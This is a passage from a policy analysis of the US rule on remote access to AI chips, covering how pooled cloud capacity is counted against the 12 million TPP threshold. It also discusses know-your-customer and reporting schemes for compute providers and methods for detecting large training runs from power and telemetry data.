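| Monthly averages | 1,300 | 20.6 million |
| Most they can hold at once | 2,500 | 39.6 million |
| Sum of contract maximums | 4,000 | 63.3 million |

If both are covered companies, every row is above the threshold, although A's quota and average were each below it when A was counted alone. On an access-based reading, the correct total is 2,500 chips, not the 4,000 in the last row. The difference has no legal effect here, but it could for smaller customers. If A and B were each guaranteed 100 chips and could borrow the same 400, they could hold at most 600 together (9.5 million TPP), but their maximums would add up to 1,000 (15.8 million TPP).

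### More than half of what?

BIS also reinterpreted the older control from 2023, § 744.23, which applies to chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. In the new rule's preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that the phrase was never limited to buyers and direct recipients, and that it also covers chips for a data centre where a covered company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user".

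This test measures a share of a data centre's compute, so it applies to different data centres from the 12 million TPP threshold in § 744.24. If a Chinese company uses 60 of the 100 H100s in a data centre, it uses under 1 million TPP but 60% of the compute, so only the older control applies. If it uses 10,000 of 100,000 H100s, its share is only 10%, but it uses more than 13 times the § 744.24 threshold.

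In a pool, the share depends on the same choice among quota, average and peak. It also depends on what "total compute" means. It could be all the chips in the building or only the chips in use. Suppose the other customers of the 4,000-chip pool hold 1,500 chips throughout the month:

| What the covered company has | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed quota, 500 | All chips, 4,000 | 12.5% |
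| Monthly average, 650 | All chips, 4,000 | 16% |
| Monthly average, 650 | Average number in use, 2,150 | 30% |
| Peak, 2,000 | All chips, 4,000 | 50% |
| Peak, 2,000 | Chips in use during the burst, 3,500 | 57% |

The share in the fourth row is exactly half, so it isn't "greater than 50 percent", but it would be if one of the pool's other chips broke down and the operator removed it. The whole-pool reading makes no sense for this test, because every tenant with an uncapped contract would have a 100% share and a data centre can't have several primary users. An average over a long period seems the most natural way to identify a *primary* user, whereas a peak suits a limit on how much a company can reach. The same month's log could therefore reasonably give 650 chips for the primary-user test and 2,000 for the limit.

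BIS treats the 50% test as law that was already in force, which raises a separate question of fairness. It advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose this voluntarily. National Law Review sharply criticizes what it regards as a retroactive ban, since the 2023 text didn't expressly mention computing as a service. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* shows that BIS took a narrower approach in May 2025, when it warned that supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. An operator that wants to check its share for 2024 may need scheduler logs from that year, which it had no obvious reason to keep.

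### Knowing the customer's customer

Chip suppliers don't have access to a data centre's scheduler, so they must ask the data centre about its customers. BIS expects them to obtain information about its know-your-customer checks, including whether covered companies or people in the listed countries own or control any of its customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

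To apply the threshold, the supplier needs to know both who owns a customer and how many chips the customer rents. A list of customers and their parent companies shows that a Chinese company rents from the data centre, but not whether it rents 50 chips or 5,000. The data centre has to choose one of the readings to produce that number, so two data centres with identical logs could honestly report 500 and 2,000 chips for the same kind of contract.

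According to the preamble passage that Holland & Knight quotes, § 744.24 also covers access for a customer from elsewhere that trains or helps train AI models for a covered company, or provides models to one. If a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in Germany and uses 100 of them to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, counting all its chips gives 15.8 million TPP, while counting only those used for the carmaker gives 1.6 million. The smaller number seems fairer, but the cloud company needs a record of jobs to calculate it and may have only a record of customers.

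Providing models is an even wider category. A company that sells access to a chatbot may have thousands of business customers, and one of them may have a Chinese parent company. If one such customer were enough to count all the seller's chips, the rule would apply to much of the ordinary AI trade.

If, after delivery, a data centre begins to provide covered companies with capacity above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs authorisation, even if no chip moves. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that US-owned data centres abroad have no exemption. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn recipients about this rule.

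In a pool, a scheduler can change the number of chips a customer holds automatically. Suppose a covered company holds its 500 guaranteed H100s at 2 a.m., and the scheduler lends it another 258 idle ones, for a total of 758. If the peak counts, the operator has made a transfer that needs a licence, which it may undo an hour later when the chips' usual users return. If the contract maximum counts, the operator passed the threshold when it signed the contract, which is much easier for lawyers and auditors to work with.

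### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre doesn't need to count computing power that it provides only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content to users. Online shops and video apps use such tools. Systems that generate new text, images, video or software don't qualify, even if they also make recommendations. The supplier must send BIS a report. According to Katten, it includes the customer's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks performed.

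The exception requires that chips be used exclusively for recommendations, and pooled chips rarely are. The same H100 might rank videos in the evening and train a language model after midnight. To show that the exception applies, the operator would have to reserve chips for recommendations or log every job. A customer's own description of its jobs would be weak evidence, since users can give a job any name in the scheduler.

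Mixed use also makes the amount uncertain. Suppose a Chinese video company uses 2,000 H100s for recommendations and 100 for a chatbot. If the exception covers the 2,000, only the chatbot's 100 chips count, for a total of 1.6 million TPP. If the chatbot means the access is no longer "exclusively" for recommendations, all 2,100 chips count and the total is 33.2 million. The company could remove the doubt by running its chatbot in an unconnected data centre.

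ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, regards the exception as one of the main risks to the rule. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is probably ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exception broadly, much of the capacity the rule targets could qualify.

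Katten points out that the regulation exempts recommender systems, but according to the preamble, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten recommends that companies confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Ninety days to get a licence

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant", though BIS seems to mean more than 12 million TPP. It is unclear whether the 90-day period covers service to the customer in the 4,000-chip pool. The customer's guaranteed quota is too small to qualify, and if its burst took place in October, the operator would have to decide whether to count chips that have since gone back to other users.

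BIS will review applications case by case. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the rule leaves open which factors BIS will consider and what happens to a data centre that applies but has no licence after 90 days. BIS has warned only of "future export restrictions". An operator still without a licence at that point may have to choose between cutting off a customer and risking its supply of new chips.

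### Data centres inside the United States

A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia falls outside § 744.24. According to National Law Review, nobody has exported the chips, because they are still in a US data centre. Nor is the rental a "transfer (in-country)", which means a change within a *foreign* country. The article also cites the note on customer checks, which mentions only the "foreign data center".

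This follows from the decision to regulate rentals through hardware exports, but it looks odd for a rule about remote access, since the tenant's location and the arithmetic are the same in both cases. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point and raises the possibility that Chinese laboratories will start renting at scale in Virginia.

Pools that cross the border are harder to classify. Suppose one scheduler runs a site in Virginia and another in Germany, and a covered company has 500 H100s at each. If the sites are linked data centres and both count, the company has 15.8 million TPP. If only the German site counts, it has 7.9 million. A pool like Singularity could move the company's jobs from Germany to Virginia during the night, which would change the company's TPP count.

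### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS advised in January 2009 that the export regulations don't cover cloud computing capacity, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500. The new rule makes a large exception to that advice but doesn't withdraw it for cloud computing in general.

It is unclear whether BIS can do this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud access, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale considers it notable that BIS acted without the change in the law that it had seemed to think necessary. A court might ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had the power.

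BIS has a stronger case for applying the rule to a supplier that is about to send chips abroad, because that is an export, and US rules have long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use the goods. Its case is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips years ago and takes on a new tenant, because no chip crosses a border or changes hands and the tenant receives a service. WilmerHale also observes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. An operator challenging the rule would probably raise that omission first.

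### How much computing do Chinese companies rent?

ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provides roughly a fifth of China's AI computing power as of November 2026. The rented share is higher, about a third, for computing power that Chinese developers could use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, which ChinaTalk compares to the computing power Anthropic was using by the end of 2025.

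ChinaTalk calls these numbers "illustrative, not gospel", with good reason. In April, it put the rented share of all Chinese computing at more than a third, but its new model gives a much lower figure. The evidence for individual sites is also indirect. Sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October, but ChinaTalk describes their tenants only as likely to be Chinese.

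Attributing a site's capacity to its probable tenants works well if one company rents the whole building. If the tenants share the building with others, the estimate is too high. Nobody can see small rentals in ordinary cloud pools from outside, so missing them makes the estimate too low. These rentals matter less for training the largest models, and ChinaTalk's calculation of capacity for that training leaves out clusters of 2,000 chips or fewer.

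The rule's effect is even more uncertain. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's advanced computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half of it would cause a delay of a little over five months. The share stopped will depend on the licences that BIS grants, the recommender exception and how many chips reach Chinese companies through intermediaries. Uncertainty about this share explains about half of the spread in the model's results. These delays are in computing power, and ChinaTalk expects the gap in the quality of AI models to be narrower.

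### Is 12 million TPP too low?

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much in a year without a licence. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s need 386 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. A covered company just over the US threshold might be a carmaker's research office or a mid-sized software firm, and it could not realistically train one of the world's most advanced models on those chips.

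The best argument for a low threshold is that companies can easily avoid a high one by splitting their rentals. Chinese companies would need almost 1,600 arrangements to rent the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s in unlinked portions of 757. With a threshold of 100,000 H100s, about the size of the clusters covered by the 2023 reporting duty, they would need only 12. Small portions are also less useful for training, because a large training run needs fast links among its chips.

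ChinaTalk adds that the threshold is low enough to cover large inference deployments. A company that has copied or stolen a model still needs computing power to offer it to many users. A threshold designed only for training runs could miss this use, particularly if the company serves each region from a different data centre.

The choice between counting a tenant's quota, average use or peak use matters more when the threshold is low. A tenant with 100,000 reserved H100s is far above 12 million TPP on all three measures. A tenant with 500 guaranteed chips and a right to borrow more may be above the threshold on one measure and below it on another. Tenants of this size are also the most likely to share a pool.

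According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year. If that is right, most of the extra work will fall on suppliers and data centres that have to investigate their customers and then find that no licence is needed.

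## What should cloud providers report, and can it be checked?

A data centre that has to answer a chip supplier's questions about its tenants already holds some of the answers. It knows who pays, which chips each customer held and for how long, and usually how much power the servers drew and how much data they exchanged. It normally doesn't know what the customer's programs were computing. Heim and colleagues sorted this information by whether providers already collect it and how easily a customer could falsify it, drawing on six interviews with commercial providers and on published privacy policies:

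| Information | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of server, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | By changing the program, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server readings | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some do | By changing the program, probably at a cost in speed |
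| Contents of a job | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not apply |

The billing data is the hardest to falsify. But none of the data that providers collect reveals the size of a customer's model or how many chips the customer rents elsewhere. Providers meter the traffic into and out of a cluster. Heavy traffic during a run can suggest that outside servers took part, but it doesn't show how many chips those servers contain.

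### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues want providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, in four roles. A *securer* protects the building, hardware and network against theft of customers' models. Good current practice is probably enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed groups. A *record keeper* stores information about customers and their use of chips. A *verifier* compares that information with what the customer has declared. If a customer claims to be training several small models, for example, the verifier checks whether the pattern of use fits. An *enforcer* limits or cuts off customers that break the rules. Providers can already close an account, but they can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

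Keeping records is separate from reporting them to a government. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have providers keep the records themselves and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. They would reserve automatic reports for cases such as very large training runs, so a provider could log every job but report nothing about nearly all of its customers.

### Identity checks above a threshold

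*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies that rent out AI chips should have to identify their customers, as banks do. Once a customer's use of compute passed a threshold, the provider would record the customer's legal name, proof of incorporation, directors and tax number. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It would ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it. The provider would then watch for changes, such as activity that looks like training from a customer that claimed to be running a chatbot. It would report to the government only those customers that matched a "high-risk" profile.

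The threshold would be set in FLOP, which the provider would estimate from chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without completing the checks would lose access. On 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a customer takes 292 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the 80% warning leaves the provider 58 days to finish its checks. On 100,000 H100s it leaves six days, a short time to trace the owners of a shell company. Egan and Heim respond that customers renting that many chips have to book scarce GPUs in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider can start the checks before the first job runs.

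They also expect few borderline cases, because most customers will either stay far below the threshold or intend to exceed it from the start. That is plausible at 10²⁶ operations, but less so for a limit like the 12 million TPP in the US remote-access rule, which an ordinary software company could reach.

A customer's total is also larger than any one of its training runs. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as training it, because developers make repeated attempts. A customer whose total reaches 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their threshold uses the same unit as the training laws, but it applies to a customer's total compute rather than to a single model.

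The history of bank reporting suggests that reporting duties need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce the banks' duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led more customers to split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice that Congress made a crime.

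### The US proposal of January 2024

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a draft rule that would put part of this idea into law. US companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report transactions that could allow those customers to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to check their own customers' identities and pass on reports of such training. A provider with a good security programme could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

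The identity checks would apply to far more customers than Egan and Heim's, because the draft sets no minimum amount of compute. Someone in Lisbon who rented a single small server would have to prove who they were. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of covered services also includes domain-name services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their users. The checks would be a big change for the industry. Companies had told the department that they normally asked new customers for an email address and a payment method, and had no standard list of other information to collect.

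A year after the department proposed the rule, it had still not brought it into force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which describes a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Providers would have a year after a final rule to set up their identity checks, according to Mondaq. By March 2025 President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks come from an older order, which he signed in January 2021, so that revocation didn't remove their legal basis. It is unclear whether the department still intends to finish the rule.

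### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is planning to collect information from data centres instead of from cloud companies. Operators would disclose each facility's GPU imports, power use, location, operator and very large customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The government wants to monitor each data centre throughout its life, not only at approval. The requirement will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, the trade minister says in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). A bill on data centres should reach parliament in 2027.

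The ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' China-based customers. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post, finds this understandable, since operators didn't have to disclose such information before and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. He adds that colocation operators, which provide the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers, may know little about who ultimately uses the chips. For example, one might rent a hall to a cloud company that sells capacity to a reseller, whose customer trains the model. The operator could truthfully name the cloud company as its client without knowing who trained the model.

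The power figures allow only a rough check on the imports. Tom's Hardware notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000 watts, but that neither necessarily draws its rated power, and that processors, networking and cooling also use electricity. Even if the GPUs alone were known to use 10 megawatts at their rated power, they could be 14,286 H100s or 10,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 60% more TPP. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable checks would need physical inventories or a way to track individual chips.

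### Three ways to report

A government could ask for regular lists of chips, for reports on large customers, or for reports on large training runs. All three have precedents. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required some companies to send an account of their chips twice a year, the remote-access rule uses a limit on what customers can reach, and the Commerce Department's draft asks about training. In simplified form, the designs compare as follows:

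| | Inventory of chips | Report on a large allocation | Report on a large job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fixed date, such as the end of June | A contract lets a customer hold more chips than a set limit | A training run passes a FLOP limit |
| Time window | Chips present that day, with arrivals and removals since the last report | The day the contract takes effect, and any later increase | From the run's first job to its last |
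| Resellers | Report only chips they own | Name their own large customers to the provider | Pass on chip-hours and what customers declare about training |
| Affiliates | Parent company reports for its subsidiaries | Customers with the same parent count as one | Their work counts if it went into the same model |
| Cost | Low: the provider has stock records | Moderate: ownership checks on larger customers | High: the provider must link jobs and question customers |
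| Privacy loss | Reveals the provider's size and sites | Reveals who rents a lot of capacity | Reveals who is training, when and on what scale |

The costs are rough judgements, since nobody has run the three counting methods side by side. To see how differently the methods work, suppose a provider has 20,000 H100s. A developer rents 4,000 directly, and its subsidiary rents another 4,000 through a reseller. They train one model on all 8,000 for 60 days.

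The inventory lists 20,000 chips before, during and after the run, and doesn't mention the developer. If the limit for allocations is 5,000 chips, neither contract exceeds it, so the provider files a report only if it looks past the reseller and finds that the two customers have the same parent. In that case the government learns about the 8,000 chips on the first day, but it can't tell what they are for, because the report would be the same for a company running a chatbot on 8,000 chips.

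Whether a job must be reported depends on its total number of operations. At 40% utilisation, each half of the run performs 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below a limit of 10²⁵, so the provider again has to add the two halves together. The whole run passes the limit on its 37th day. If the government wants to ask about safety measures before training starts, the report comes too late, unless customers must also announce their plans.

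The job report also asks how much computation went into a single model, which the provider can't directly measure. It can add up a customer's chip-hours, but it doesn't know which of them went into one model unless the customer declares it. Heim and colleagues call totalling chip-hours "compute accounting" and point out that a customer's total is an upper bound for any single run. The provider can therefore clear most customers without asking them anything. An H100 can perform at most about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in 8-bit arithmetic, so a customer that has used fewer than 14 million H100-hours (1,600 chips running for a year) can't have done a run of 10²⁶ operations on that provider's H100s.

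If providers use customers' totals instead of job totals, they also need to decide when to start counting. A chatbot company that keeps 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation passes 10²⁶ operations after about 19 months without training a model. Counting only the past 12 months keeps its total at 6.2 × 10²⁵. A shorter window would exclude more such companies but could miss part of a long training run.

### Adding up one customer's use

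A limit on a customer's use has little effect if each provider counts that use separately. Developers have ordinary reasons to rent from several providers, such as price and shortages. Anthropic, for example, has many suppliers.

A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the developer uses three providers in turn for 30 days each, each provider handles 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the limit. But each also has a customer using 32,500 chips, which is unusual enough to attract attention. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total. If the developer instead uses all three providers at once for 90 days, each supplies about 10,800 chips and handles 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so both the rate and the total that each provider records are only a third of the whole run's.

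The EU's training threshold relies on the developer, which has the bills from all its cloud providers, to add up the compute it used. A government that wants a figure independent of the developer has to get it from the providers, either by letting them compare their records with each other or by collecting their reports in one place.

Egan and Heim favour information sharing among providers, but note that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about customers. They are somewhat encouraged by a statement from US antitrust authorities that well-designed schemes for sharing information on cyber threats were unlikely to cause problems. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the others. In its basic form, this would show that two providers share a customer,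 but not how many chips that customer holds in total. It would also miss a customer that used a different subsidiary at each provider, unless both providers recorded the parent company.

A government agency could calculate the total more simply. For each large customer, it would need to know the ultimate parent company, the chip model, the number of chips and the dates. For an allocation limit, the agency would add up only the chips that the customer could hold on the same day, so that work moved from one provider to another wasn't counted twice. For a FLOP limit, it would add up all the operations, regardless of when they took place.

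No single agency could do this for providers worldwide. Banking has a similar problem, and Egan and Heim describe a network of 166 national financial intelligence units that exchange information on money laundering. A network for compute would have to include rivals such as the United States and China, or it would miss whatever a developer rented outside it.

### Comparing two accounts of the same run

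A regulator that has reports from both the provider and the developer can check one against the other. The provider's GPU-hours and the developer's total operations together imply a utilisation:

**implied utilisation = operations reported by the developer ÷ (GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

In the earlier run of 7.2 million GPU-hours on H100s, utilisation was 42%. If the developer reports only 3 × 10²⁴ operations for it, the implied utilisation is 12%. There may be a good explanation, such as failed runs or chips that spent half the time on inference, and the developer's job log should show it. The check doesn't help if the developer leaves out a provider, because the figures for the other providers can still be consistent.

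More demanding checks examine the training itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should keep occasional records of the model they are training, and that developers should save copies of the model from different points in the run. An inspector could later repeat short stretches of the training to see whether one saved copy leads to the next, and compare the copies with the chips' records. This could confirm how large a run was, which most other methods cannot do. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, object that using the chips' records means trusting hardware that the operator controls. If a pool moves jobs between chips, an inspector would also have to collect the records from every chip the run had used.

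Customers may eventually be able to prove some facts about a job without revealing the job itself. Many recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area that isolates code and data even from the company that runs the server. Providers sell this as "confidential computing". Heim and colleagues hope that customers could use it to prove, for example, that they had run a certain safety test. In 2024, nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use. With this feature, the provider can also see even less of what its customers are doing, although it still has the billing data.

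### Recognising training by its behaviour

Workload classification means trying to infer what chips are being used for from measurements of their activity and data traffic, without reading the program. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, moves data among them in regular patterns and has little contact with the internet, while a chatbot's traffic rises and falls with its users.

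Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten kinds of model, using records from a research cluster at MIT. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, which is a different task. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers ran most of the jobs, on a few types of hardware, so real customers' jobs would vary more. They also think even a 5% error rate may be too high if every alarm leads to a report.

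Chip counts are useful even when the aim is to find training runs, because a provider can use them to exclude small jobs before classifying the rest. Imagine a provider with 10,000 jobs, of which ten are large training runs, and a classifier that correctly labels 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other jobs. It finds nine or ten of the training runs but also raises about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in fifty is correct. If the provider first excludes every job that used too few chip-hours to matter, and 40 jobs remain, including the ten training runs, the same classifier raises only one or two false alarms.

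Three studies from 2026 test what different instruments can detect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses readings taken once a second from the chip's own sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, and tested their classifier on models that weren't in its training data. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

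| Study | Where the instrument is | Result if nobody hides the training | Result against attempts to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | On the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | On one GPU's power cables | 97% accuracy on 930 recordings | Holds up against many methods, but not all |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At the building's power supply | Finds at least 96% of runs in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | Finds at least 87% over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

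The percentages aren't directly comparable, because accuracy and the share of runs found are different measures and the studies used different test cases. The first two methods also require instruments on or next to every chip. A facility meter is much easier to install, and an inspector can keep it out of the operator's control.

The meter works because power use follows a regular cycle during training. In each step, the chips first calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. A step lasts roughly a second, so a meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough. The cycle's timing drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues use a method from sonar that follows a signal as its timing changes. Inference has no such regular cycle because the mix of requests changes all the time.

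With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, an honest operator would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Combining the periods solves this and makes training harder to hide. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but in only 13% of runs over a day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

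These results come from a simulation in which a single dominant job has 90% of the data centre's peak power, and small training runs and fine-tuning share the rest. This resembles a site that one developer has rented in full. In a pool with 300 tenants, the power signal from a training run on a tenth of the chips would be much fainter, and the meter couldn't show whose run it was. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that the meter detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it.

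Inspectors could also rely less on instruments by limiting how the chips are connected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests restricting fast communication to small groups of, for example, 128 chips. Such a group can run a chatbot but is poorly suited to very large training runs. This restriction would suit a data centre that promised to do only inference, but it would work badly for a mixed pool, because the scheduler could no longer combine chips from different groups for a customer with permission to train.

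The same report describes a way to check a promise about one particular model. An inspector reads the code once while measuring the chips' power draw, and afterwards checks only whether the power draw still matches. On pooled chips, the inspector would need a new baseline whenever the scheduler brought in another model. In Ant Group's simulation, the scheduler switched models many times a day on each card. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking a customer's declaration, using recordings from an H200 that include training hidden inside declared inference.

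None of these instruments measures a run's total operations. An inspector who detects training still needs the number of chips and the dates, which come from the provider's records, to tell whether the run is closer to 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that splitting a run also makes classification harder. But the telemetry study cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that inspectors can detect a run divided among providers if they can classify the work at each one.

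### Confidentiality and burden

Companies treat their use of chips as a business secret. A competitor who learned that a developer had tripled its allocation could guess that a new model was on the way. Providers can reduce this risk by reporting to the government through a secure channel and keeping the detailed logs themselves until someone has a legal reason to ask for them. Someone could still steal the reports, and the most useful ones would describe the most valuable projects.

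Better instruments can expose more confidential information. Heim and colleagues warn that some server readings could reveal details of a customer's data. The telemetry study cites a 2022 experiment in which the magnetic field around GPU power cables revealed the structure of a neural network. A probe precise enough to recognise training might therefore also reveal part of a model's design. A slow meter on the whole building presumably reveals much less, which is another reason to use one where a single developer uses most of the site.

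Customers may also distrust the government that receives the reports. Heim and colleagues write that in 2022 the US government used its intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A European company might move its work elsewhere if a US provider had to report on it to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then share some of the information. This might reassure customers in allied countries, but it offers nothing to Chinese companies, the customers US officials most want to know about.

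The other common objection is cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime. They expect a far smaller burden for compute, because only a handful of customers at a few large providers would exceed a high threshold. I think this reply works for the scheme they propose but not for the Commerce Department's draft, which would check every foreign customer. Some companies told the department that identity checks would also be futile, since skilled attackers can get past them. A false name and a stolen payment card may be enough to rent one server for a day, but probably not to get a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

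Reports are least reliable when the provider has a stake in the customer's success. Google develops models on its own chips, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, one of its largest customers. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for false reports in such cases and recommend outside scrutiny, spot checks and protection for whistleblowers. If the provider and the developer are the same company, comparing their reports proves little, because the same people could have written both.
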